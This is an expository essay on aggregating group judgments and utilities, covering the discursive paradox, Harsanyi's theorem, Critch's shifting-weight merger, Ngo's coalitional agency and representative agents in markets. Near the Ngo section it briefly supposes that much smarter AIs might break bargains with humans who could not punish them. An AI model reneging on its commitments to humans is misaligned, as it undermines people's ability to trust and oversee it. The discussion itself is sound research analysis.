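In *The One and the Many*, the source of List and Pettit's contract case, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) rejected a fixed choice between the two methods. They wanted judges who meet the paradox to discuss it openly and then take a "metavote" on which method to use, weighing factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the verdict or the reasons matter more. But by then the judges can probably see which verdict each method would produce. In the contract case, judges 1 and 2 could vote for the method that clears the defendant.

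A group that wants to treat every claim alike has to give up something else. With three claims, it could stay consistent by requiring more than two-thirds support for each, but every vote in the contract case is two to one, so the court would decide nothing. It could give one person the power to settle conflicts, as companies in effect do with their directors. Or its members might happen to line up from left to right so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group the judgments of the middle member, which are consistent because they come from one consistent person, just as Duncan Black's median voter supplied the committee's ranking.

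### Whether such a group is an agent

The company has decided on the pay sacrifice for stated reasons, though none of its three workers favours it. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that such groups really are agents, over and above their members. On their account, a system is an agent if it has a view of the world and some aims, and acts on them in a reasonably rational way, whatever its parts are made of. A group that acts over a long period has to keep its judgments consistent, or it will go back on its earlier commitments. By their theorem, it can't guarantee consistency if it settles each claim only by what its members think about that claim. Its judgment on one claim has to depend on what they think about others.

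Suppose that in a second court, judges 1 and 2 both think there was a contract but no breach, while judge 3 still thinks there were both. The votes on liability are no, no and yes, as before. But most of the judges now deny a breach, so the premise-based procedure clears the defendant. Someone who knew only each judge's view on liability couldn't tell the two courts apart. Two courts whose judges hold the same views can also reach opposite verdicts if one uses the premise-based procedure and the other the conclusion-based one. List and Pettit infer that we can't explain what such groups do without attributing attitudes to the groups themselves. The members and the way they are organized fix everything the group thinks, so List and Pettit don't suppose there is a mysterious group mind.

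*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this inference is invalid. The court's verdict depends on what the judges think about other questions, but it doesn't follow that facts about the court are hard to reduce to facts about the judges. Anyone with the full table of votes and the rule can easily work out the verdict. This seems logically right, but it leaves open whether talking about the court's attitudes is still useful to people who have only its published judgments, as most people who deal with a court do.

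Another reply is based on strategic voting. In *Collective agency and positive political theory*, Moen (2024) observes that political theorists who use formal models usually take these aggregation problems to show that groups are not rational decision-makers, the opposite of List and Pettit's conclusion. He thinks strategic behaviour matters here, and the contract case shows how. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but wants the defendant to go free. Under the premise-based procedure, judge 1 can get that result by denying the contract. The court then reaches the verdict most of its judges wanted, and the procedure that was supposed to give it a mind of its own has made no difference. If judges 1 and 2 are both determined to clear the defendant and don't know how the others will vote, each may deny every premise to be safe, including one that all three accept. The court would then publish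 a finding that none of its judges believes. *Groups as fictional agents* (2025) concludes that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals.

The strength of this objection depends on what the members care about. A judge who mainly wants the court's findings to be correct has no reason to misreport under the premise-based procedure. In large organizations, often nobody votes on every question. If lawyers judge whether a project is legal, engineers whether it is safe and accountants whether it is affordable, the firm can approve it even though no employee has formed an opinion on the whole project, so there is no hidden majority preference for the approval to reveal.

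Rovane (2014) argues that List and Pettit can't consistently be realists about group agents while reserving the status of natural persons for human beings. She also argues that rational unity always takes effort and will, and that it can arise in a group, in part of a human being or across a whole human life. If she is right, a group that works to keep its judgments consistent is doing what a person does, and being made up of people doesn't count against its being a person.

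Even on List and Pettit's view, a group needs more than consistent judgments to have a goal. Pettit (2023) later listed five elements of group agency, including flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individual members and a capacity for commitment. A court could have consistent opinions about contracts without trying to bring anything about. The workers' company is closer to having a goal because it acts on its judgments, but an observer couldn't predict what it will do next from one decision about a safety guard.

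### Why interviewing the members is not enough

Whether such a group is really an agent matters less for friendliness than its ability to act on a coherent view that no majority of its members holds. Suppose three engineers run a chemical plant that must shut down if its valve, pump or pressure sensor is faulty. Each is convinced that a different part is faulty and thinks the other two are fine. If they vote on each part in turn, every part passes by two votes to one and the plant keeps running. An inspector who interviewed the engineers separately would meet three careful people who all wanted to shut the plant down, and might reasonably conclude that it was safely managed.

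To predict what the plant will do, the inspector would need to know what each engineer thinks about each part, which questions they vote on, how the answers combine, and whether they vote honestly. A single engineer who foresaw the result could shut the plant down by calling all three parts faulty, so in this case a dishonest vote would make the plant safer. A direct vote on shutting down would also close the plant, without any dishonesty, but the engineers would still disagree about which part to repair.

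## Two parties who merge their utility functions

The committee and the court had problems because they combined votes. Parties who know each other's utility functions can combine those instead. Suppose Carol leaves the committee, and Ann and Ben buy a machine to choose between plans A, B and C for them. As before, Ann values the three plans at 10, 5 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 10 and 5. They want the machine to have one utility function, so that its preferences never form a cycle, and to follow any preference they share.

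### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that there is essentially one way to do this. Suppose that each member maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

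U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + b

The weights w are all positive, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The version in Mongin (1994) assumes only the part about indifference. It leads to the same formula but allows zero or negative weights, so the group could ignore a member or even work against one.

An example with three outcomes shows why the formula has to be a sum. The first gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, the second gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and the third gives them 5 each. A fair coin toss between the first two has an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and the group must be indifferent too. But the group also maximizes expected utility, so its utility for the toss, and therefore for the third outcome, must be the average of its utilities for the first two. The same argument works for other outcomes and other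 odds, and only a weighted sum gives the required average in every case.

If Ann and Ben each have a weight of one half, the machine values plan A at 5, plan B at 7.5 and plan C at 2.5, so it chooses B. It would choose A only if Ann's weight were more than two-thirds. It would never choose C, because both Ann and Ben prefer B to C.

Unlike the committee, this machine clearly has a goal. Anyone who knows the weights can predict its choices, including choices between gambles it has never been offered. The goal belongs to Ann and Ben jointly, and nobody else has any weight in the formula. If Ann and Ben both profit from polluting a river, the machine will pollute it, whatever that does to the people downstream.

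### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the scale of each member's utilities is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10 and keep the weights at one half, the machine values plan A at 50 and plan B at 30, so it chooses A. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a common scale. Ann and Ben could agree to give each person's best plan a 1 and worst plan a 0, but then the machine would treat someone who hardly cares about the decision just like someone whose life depends on it.

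Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem's utilities represent preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. Still, she agrees that the theorem supports utilitarianism only if we assume that the scales of utility and well-being coincide.

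Ann and Ben could also bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If failure would leave both with 0, plan B has a product of 5 × 10 = 50 and the other plans have products of 0, so they choose B. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, and B still has the largest product, so Nash's rule works without a common scale.

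However, the result does depend on what happens without a deal. Suppose Ann could get 4 on her own while Ben would still get nothing. The product of their gains is then highest with a lottery that gives A a 40% chance and B a 60% chance. Ann expects 7 and Ben expects 6, for gains of 3 and 6. In effect, Ann has bargained her weight up to two-thirds. At exactly that weight, the machine is indifferent between A, B and every lottery between them, so Ann and Ben would have to separately instruct it to use the lottery they agreed on.

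### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's group sees no value in deciding fairly by lot. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and they have equal claims to it. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, gives each of them a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The total is 1 whether Ann or Ben gets it. If they toss a coin, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is still 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's group is indifferent between the three options, but many people would say that the toss is better.

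A group that strictly prefers the coin toss violates the independence axiom. If it doesn't mind whether Ann or Ben gets the kidney, replacing Ann with Ben on tails should make no difference. But that replacement turns "Ann on heads, Ann on tails" into "Ann on heads, Ben on tails", which is the coin toss. Nash's product of their expected utilities is 0 for either sure outcome and 0.25 for the toss, so a group that used it to rank lotteries would prefer the toss and violate independence too.

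Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, discuss a common reply, which the philosopher John Broome made in 1991. Broome argued that if a lottery has a benefit, we should include that benefit in the description of its outcomes. If Ann wins the kidney in a fair toss, Ben has at least had a chance, but if someone simply picks Ann, Ben has been treated unfairly. Suppose unfair treatment lowers the loser's utility by 0.1. Total utility is then 0.9 if someone picks either patient and 1 if they toss the coin, so a group that follows Harsanyi's formula will toss the coin without violating independence.

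As with the guest who leaves the last apple, this redescription is acceptable if the group's concern for fairness also shows in its other choices, for example if it would refuse to use a loaded coin. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but doubt that it is enough, since somebody still has to explain how to redescribe the outcomes without creating a contradiction. One difficulty is that the axioms require the group to rank every lottery over its outcomes, including one in which "Ann wins the kidney in a fair toss" is certain. This is contradictory, because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair.

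They suggest that a 50% chance of getting the kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the kidney's value. If that chance is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss has a total utility of 1.2. This approach still adds up the members' utilities, but it gives up Harsanyi's assumption that the members maximize expected utility in the ordinary way.

A group that prefers the toss also has a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose it lands in Ann's favour. If the group considers only what can still happen, it again faces a choice between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin, so it will keep wanting to toss again and never hand over the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that such a group can reasonably take the past into account, and so can carry out its original plan. But then its choices are path-dependent, and an observer would have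 to know whether it has already tossed a coin to predict whether it will toss one or give Ann the kidney.

### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows and agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what can happen when they don't. In a version of its example, Ann and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Ben is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Ann the whole cake if it looks red and Ben the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet and only 20 from sharing, so both prefer the bet.

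A machine with equal weights and a single estimate of the probability of red would refuse the bet, because the bet gives one person the whole cake whatever its colour, for a total utility of 30, whereas sharing has a total of 40. Unequal weights wouldn't make the machine accept the bet either. If Ann's weight is more than two-thirds, she gets the cake whatever its colour, and if it is less than one-third, Ben does. In between, the machine always splits the cake. Critch proves that any fixed weighting is worse than the bet for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate.

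The conflict is quite general. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) presents the Probability Agreement Theorem. If the members and the group all satisfy the axioms of expected utility and the group respects unanimity, they must all assign the same probability to every event. People usually disagree about some probabilities, so a group will usually have to give up either coherence or unanimity.

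It might combine beliefs and values separately, for instance by averaging the members' probabilities and adding their utilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this doesn't work either. They considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. If such a group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another, then one member's beliefs always become the group's.

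We might doubt whether a group should respect this sort of unanimity. Ann and Ben agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake's colour, and they can't both be right. Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont thought individuals should have the last word on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. If two countries both prefer war to a settlement because each is sure that it would win, a machine that acted for both and respected unanimity would start the war.

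One solution is to respect unanimity about final outcomes but not about gambles. If everyone would rather have peace than defeat, the group should too, but it needn't adopt everyone's preference for a risky war. Broome had argued for this approach himself, but he describes what he considers a strong objection, that hardly anything is a final outcome. How much I want to swim with friends, for example, depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on how likely I am to drown. Broome doesn't regard the objection as conclusive, because complete descriptions of a possible world might serve as final outcomes.

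### Weight shifts to the better forecaster

Critch keeps unanimity but gives up the single set of beliefs. He considers a machine whose policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own estimate, without being worse for the other. He proves that the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has observed.

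Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and the machine then observes an event to which Ann had given a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.3. Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total of 0.6, so that they add up to 1, gives 0.75 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. If the machine then observes a second event to which they had given the same probabilities, Ann's weight rises from 0.75 to 0.9. If the first event had not happened, Ann's weight would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.125 and Ben's would have risen to 0.875.

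This is because a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of what Ann and Ben each expect before the machine has observed anything. Ann thinks the event is likely, so what the machine does if it happens affects her expectation much more than Ben's. In that case, Ann's utility counts in proportion to her weight multiplied by her probability. In the cake example, suppose Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that the cake will look red. If it does, Ann's weight of 0.75 is above two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake. Ben expects 0.7 × 30 = 21 from this arrangement, slightly more than he expects from sharing.

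When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula. When their beliefs differ, the weights change by the same calculation as in Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. The machine behaves as if one party, Ann or Ben, were right about both the facts and what is worth pursuing, and as if each observation were evidence about which one. But good forecasts are not evidence of good values. If Ben's aims are good for people but his forecasts are poor, a machine that served both parties equally at first may end up serving Ann almost exclusively.

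Anyone who knows the starting weights, both parties' beliefs and everything such a machine has observed can predict its choices. Someone who worked out the weights from last year's choices could easily be wrong about this year's. In Yudkowsky's terms, the machine's effective priorities change while the rule for changing the weights stays constant.

Critch acknowledges the limits of this result. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben disagrees only because he has seen something that Ann hasn't, she should want to learn what it is before betting against him. Pareto-optimality is also a weak requirement, because a machine that served only Ann would satisfy it. The parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, and they may gain by exaggerating how well they could do alone.

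In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) present a tidier version of the theorem and suggest that it could make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to rival countries than racing to build separate ones. They add that both sides must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. A country whose weight had fallen to 0.1 might well prefer to leave.

### Ngo's alternative to merging

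In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that mergers of this kind require more trust than real parties have. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A machine that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake gives the same sum. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the machine should have, but an expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer a toss to both of its results, and whoever loses has an incentive to back out. Ngo also pointed out that a party can usually learn another's utilities only by asking, and the other party may lie.

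His first complaint depends heavily on the assumption that utilities are linear. In Critch's example, where half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one, any weight between one-third and two-thirds leads to an equal split. Commenters on Ngo's post made a similar point. One added that if Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she should be just as happy with a 50% chance of twice as much. A machine indifferent to who got the cake could then give it to whoever was cheaper to supply, and both parties would expect slightly more than from a fixed split. Ngo answered that the parties would have reasons to misreport these costs, and that a party that learned it would get no more cake would want to leave.

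As an alternative, Ngo suggests coalitional agency, in which the parties agree on a procedure for making decisions, chosen so that each of them does best by following it. When two people share a cake by letting one cut and the other choose, for instance, neither has to report a utility function or trust the other's report. (The cutter can still exploit what she knows about the chooser. If Alice is cutting and knows that Bob cares only about icing, she can put slightly more than half of it on a small slice and keep the rest of the cake.) The parties could also divide up the decisions between them, vote, or take turns at random. A procedure can apply even to problems that nobody foresaw during the negotiations.

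Ngo concedes that a procedure of this kind may have no beliefs or goals of its own, even if every party has both. He hopes more elaborate procedures would have both. Prediction markets could supply the coalition's beliefs, votes could settle its values, and auctions could decide which party's plan to carry out. He calls the proposal vague and tentative, and nobody has yet shown that bargaining parties would arrive at such a design.

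Another commenter objected that two AIs negotiating a merger would accept only a Pareto-optimal deal, and that such deals are exactly those that create an expected-utility maximizer, perhaps one chosen by coin toss. This is right if the AIs share the same beliefs, know each other's utilities and can enforce the deal. If their beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal deal may require Critch's shifting weights, and the party losing influence has more and more reason to break it. A third commenter saw no need for a special kind of composite agent, since an ordinary agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want.

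Coalitions also need a way to enforce their agreements. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would hold parties inside a single mind to their agreements when nobody outside can enforce them. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. A reader suggested the Persian and Roman empires as successful coalitions because they respected local religions and customs, at least among peoples who surrendered.

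Ngo hopes that much smarter AIs would keep their bargains with humans, partly because they would give up so little by doing so, though he warns against wishful thinking. Even then, an AI would need some reason to keep its bargain. If it broke a bargain with its own future self, that self could punish it by breaking faith in turn, but humans might have no way to punish it.

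## A market of traders

Alice and Bob could trade with each other instead of merging. They would not need a shared machine, negotiated weights or votes, since a trade happens only if both agree. Suppose they own peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m and Bob's is ½ log p + log m. The logarithms mean that each extra pepper is worth less than the one before, and the halves mean that Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms.

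Alice and Bob together own 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms, and an outsider offers them one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth half a pepper to her, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth two peppers to him, so the market refuses, but it would accept the reverse trade. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but its preferences are opposite.

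Between these extremes, the price depends on Alice's share of the wealth. Alice always spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers, and Bob one-third of his. If they are equally rich, Alice ends up with 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms, Bob with 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms, and a mushroom costs one pepper. If Alice is twice as rich as Bob, she ends up with 48 peppers and 30 mushrooms, Bob with 12 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and a mushroom costs 0.8 peppers.

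No single ranking of total holdings fits all these choices, just as no ranking of the plans fitted the committee's votes. But a majority on the committee can impose a loss on the third member, whereas nobody in this market accepts a trade that makes them worse off. So no series of trades can leave Alice and Bob with their original holdings minus something. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses financial markets as his main example of a system that is very hard to exploit but has no utility function. He attributes this to a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth. Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally rich and bet heavily on an election because they disagree about who will win. The bet leaves the total number of peppers and mushrooms unchanged, but the market's later choices depend on who won the bet, which makes the market path-dependent.

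### The same price and different answers

In the first example, an observer could have seen the difference in the price. Wentworth's stronger claim is that the market can respond differently even when the price is the same. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates this with the same two utility functions. It combines a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky with a conversation that Soares, another AI researcher, had with Wentworth the next morning. The published version swaps the two traders' holdings, but the point still holds once they are corrected. At a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice is content when she holds 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob is content when he holds 1.5.

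Suppose an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would increase her peppers by half and halve her mushrooms. Her utility would change by log 1.5 + ½ log 0.5, or about +0.03 with logarithms to base 10, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would triple his peppers and halve his mushrooms. His utility would change by ½ log 3 + log 0.5, or about −0.06, so he refuses, even at twice the market price.

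The price is the same in both cases, but the market has 120,000 peppers in one and 30,000 in the other. With only Alice and Bob in the market, the totals have to differ, because anyone who knows their utility functions, the totals and the price can work out how rich each of them is.

With a third trader, the totals can be the same too. Suppose Carol's utility is log p + log m, and she owns nearly all of the 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms. A mushroom then trades for one pepper, as it does when Alice and Bob each own half the wealth. An outsider offers 90 peppers for 35 mushrooms, which would leave Carol with 150 peppers and 25 mushrooms. Her utility rises with the product of the two numbers, which would go from 3,600 to 3,750, so she accepts. If Alice and Bob each owned half the wealth instead, they would have to share what the trade left. The split that needs the fewest peppers to keep both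 as well off as before gives Alice 5 mushrooms and Bob 20, but each then needs 80 peppers. That makes 160, more than the 150 they would have, so they refuse.

*Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in markets where people trade with a program that holds a pool of assets and sets its price by a formula. The paper examines when one utility function could reproduce the traders' combined response to every state of the pool. The smallest bundles that would keep every trader as well off as before form a curve, and these curves need not all belong to a single utility function. A utility function can have only one such curve through each point, but in the paper's example two curves pass through 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms. Carol's also passes through 144 peppers and 25 mushrooms, while Alice and Bob's also passes through 160 peppers and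 25 mushrooms.

Soares replies that we should describe outcomes by who owns what. The market can then consistently treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" differently from "Bob gains 25,000 peppers". This is fair, because the traders care who gets the peppers. But it doesn't show whether the market prefers a rich Alice or a rich Bob. As Wentworth points out, traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market keeps whatever distribution it has.

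### Almost any pattern of demand

Economists often replace all the consumers in an economy with a representative agent, a single imagined utility maximizer whose choices match the economy's totals. Crooked Timber's *A snippet on representative agents* (2009) explains why this can seem harmless. If oranges cost twice as much as apples, everyone who trades in both must be willing, at the margin, to swap two apples for an orange, whatever their tastes. When Alice and Bob are equally rich, for example, both would swap a pepper for a mushroom, so they are interchangeable with Carol for very small trades, but not for large ones like the offer above.

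In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how little we can infer about a market's demand from the rationality of the people in it. Their theorem concerns an economy in which people start with some goods and trade them. A person's excess demand at given prices is what they would like to have minus what they already own, and the market's excess demand is the sum over everyone. It always has three properties:

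- It changes continuously as prices change.
- Its total value at those prices is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

The theorem is that only these three properties carry over. For any function that has them, we can construct a group of ordinary utility maximizers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above some minimum, which we can make as small as we like.

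In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) explains that a group can therefore choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which a textbook consumer never does. For example, suppose that in a small village, Alice now eats exactly two peppers with every mushroom, Bob eats exactly two mushrooms with every pepper, and neither has any use for extras. Each harvest, Alice grows 60 peppers and Bob grows 60 mushrooms, and they trade at prices set in a nearby city.

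| | Alice eats | Bob eats | Village total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mushroom costs 2 peppers | 30 peppers, 15 mushrooms | 24 peppers, 48 mushrooms | 54 peppers, 63 mushrooms |
| A pepper costs 2 mushrooms | 48 peppers, 24 mushrooms | 15 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 63 peppers, 54 mushrooms |

When mushrooms are expensive, the village takes 54 peppers and 63 mushrooms, worth 180 peppers, although 63 peppers and 54 mushrooms would have cost only 171. When peppers are expensive it does the opposite, and again the bundle it turns down is the cheaper one. The reason is that expensive mushrooms make Bob rich, and Bob likes mushrooms. Over the two harvests the village eats 117 of each, whereas Alice and Bob would have eaten 120 of each between them, and each would have had more, if they had ignored the city and traded one for one. (Soares expects sufficiently capable traders to avoid losses like this through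 side payments.)

Making people more alike doesn't help unless they are exactly alike. Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch showed the theorem still holds when everybody has the same preferences and nearly the same income. But variety sometimes helps. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which sufficiently spread-out preferences make market demand well behaved and the equilibrium unique and stable, even if the only rational thing individuals do is stay within their budgets. Such a market could look like a sensible shopper with stable tastes even though nobody in it was maximizing anything.

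Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that data on an economy's total purchases over time rarely contain the contradictions that would rule out a representative consumer. This is only weak evidence that the economy behaves like a single sensible shopper. A contradiction can appear only if people could have afforded a later year's purchases in an earlier year, and they seldom could, because incomes usually grow.

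The price can also be path-dependent. Loi and Matta (2026), in *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices*, construct economies with three or more goods and several possible equilibrium prices. They gradually move goods among three of the traders and then back, until everyone has their original holdings. Preferences and total quantities stay the same throughout. If we follow one equilibrium price continuously through these changes, we can finish at a different equilibrium price of the same economy. This is impossible with one or two goods. Loi and Matta present it as a possibility and don't claim that it is common or that real prices follow such a path. Still, it means that even a complete list of who owns what and what they want may not be enough to predict the price.

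### When a representative agent exists

In the 1950s the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a market's demand depends only on total income. If Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) is what person i buys at prices p with income yᵢ, the representative's demand D has to satisfy

D(p, y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + D₂(p, y₂) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

however the income is distributed. This requires everyone to spend an extra pound in the same way, since otherwise moving a pound from one person to another would change the total. Alice and Bob, with their original utility functions, fail the test. If a mushroom costs one pepper and Alice gives Bob wealth worth 30 peppers, she buys 20 fewer peppers and he buys only 10 more.

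Essentially only two kinds of population pass the test. In one, people have identical, homothetic preferences, meaning that at given prices they all buy goods in the same proportions, however rich they are. In the other, everyone spends any extra income on the same single good. Jerison calls such communities extremely implausible.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, agree that Gorman's representative "almost never exists", but they revive a more modest one from around 1960, whose preferences may depend on how income is distributed. This representative always exists if everyone has homothetic preferences and a fixed share of total income. To find its preferences, we take the logarithm of what it costs each person to reach a given level of utility and average these logarithms, weighted by income. If Alice and Bob always have equal incomes,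 their representative spends half its money on each good, so it has the same preferences as Carol. If Alice always has twice Bob's income, it spends five-ninths on peppers.

The shares have to be fixed, so this doesn't apply to the village, where Alice's and Bob's incomes change with the prices. Even with fixed shares, an observer who saw only total purchases couldn't tell Alice and Bob from Carol, yet a price change can affect their welfare differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have incomes of 60 each and the price of mushrooms falls from 1 to one-eighth. To do as well at the old prices, Alice would have needed twice her income and Bob four times his, so the fall is worth 60 + 180 = 240 to them. To Carol, with an income of 120, it is worth only about 219. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that the representative always gives the lowest estimate of such gains, and suggest that this may be why recent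 studies have found surprisingly small gains from international trade.

Many economic models require a representative agent to have the same kind of utility function as the people it stands for, as well as make the right purchases. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) prove that the representative's utility from the average bundle can equal the average of everyone's utilities, however the goods are divided, only if utility rises linearly with consumption. This rules out logarithmic utility and almost every other utility function that economists use.

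They find a similar problem when everyone shares the same outcome. Suppose two people each have constant risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other on a standard scale, and we add their utilities with equal weights. When the reward they share is 1, the group's risk aversion is 0.5. When it is 100, the group's risk aversion is about 0.24, because the cautious member's utility barely changes at that level. The group is therefore a different kind of agent from either member. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) offers a related warning about estimates of linear demand, finding that a representative consumer's preferences usually have no link to those of the individuals.

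### Complete markets and the weight of wealth

A market is complete if people can trade in advance for every good in every possible circumstance, for example by buying "one pepper if there is a blight". The equilibrium of a complete, competitive market is Pareto-optimal. If people's utility functions also have diminishing returns, the equilibrium maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The market then behaves like the machine that Ann and Ben bought, but nobody has to negotiate the weights, because they depend on people's initial wealth.

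With logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's, the weights are exactly proportional to wealth. If Alice is twice as rich as Bob, her weight is two-thirds and his is one-third. Maximizing the weighted sum gives her 48 peppers and 30 mushrooms and gives him 12 and 30, as in the market. Suppose a blight strikes Alice's fields. If she and Bob have already made trades to cover that possibility, they divide whatever survives by the same weights, so she still gets four-fifths of the peppers and half of the mushrooms. If she had no way to insure herself, she becomes poorer, and the market's allocation shifts toward Bob's tastes.

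So a complete market can have a goal that predicts its choices, provided its members agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, they will also use the market to bet, and influence will pass to those whose forecasts turn out best, as it did in Critch's merger. The goal belongs to the traders in proportion to their influence. Anyone with nothing to sell has a weight of zero, so a market could pursue its goal with perfect consistency while people starved.

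Kirman notes that a representative built from one equilibrium is guaranteed to match the economy only at that equilibrium. A new policy usually affects some people more than others, which changes the weights. He cites a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of a rule limiting how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rule affected only some of the investors in their model, so predictions based on the old representative were misleading after the change. Kupiec and Sharpe could construct a representative for the changed economy, but it differed from the old one.

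Real markets are far from complete, since nobody can fully insure against losing a job or choosing the wrong career. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that people close to their borrowing limit spend much of any windfall while the wealthy save most of it, so the distribution of wealth affects both demand and prices. It describes how macroeconomists have responded with newer models that track every household's wealth, or the whole distribution, whereas a representative-agent model would need only the economy's total capital.

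Treating such an economy as one agent can lead us to attribute very odd preferences to it. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of varied households that couldn't fully insure themselves and had to choose between working and not working. They found that a single household could produce the same totals only if its utility function were unstable or lacked the usual diminishing returns, even though the modeled households' own preferences were not odd. Economists often find the same thing when they fit a representative household to American data. The fitted utility function is a side effect of adding households together, so an observer would be wrong to take it for the economy's goal.

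### A representative that disagrees with everyone

Even if a representative agent predicts total purchases perfectly, at every price and every level of total income, what it prefers may not be better for the people it represents. Kirman explains this with an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984. Two people have fixed shares of total income, and their representative always buys exactly the total that they buy. But the representative prefers situation A to situation B, while both people prefer B to A.

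This disagreement can't show up in a single choice. If the group bought bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, at least one person could have afforded their part of B but chose their part of A, so that person doesn't prefer B. But the representative's preferences must also be consistent across a chain of choices. It may prefer A to C and C to B, and therefore A to B, with a different person sharing its preference at each step. The committee reached its dangerous plan D in much the same way, through a series of majority votes.

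How much this matters depends on the size of the disagreement. In the 1984 example it was tiny, and a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative agree with the others. In 1997 Jerison constructed an example with a much larger disagreement, in which everybody has the same income and the price of one good doubles. To be compensated for the price rise, the real consumers all need 56% more total income than their representative does. If the representative needs 100, they need 156. A policy that doubled the price and left total income at 130 would therefore make the representative better off and every real person worse off.

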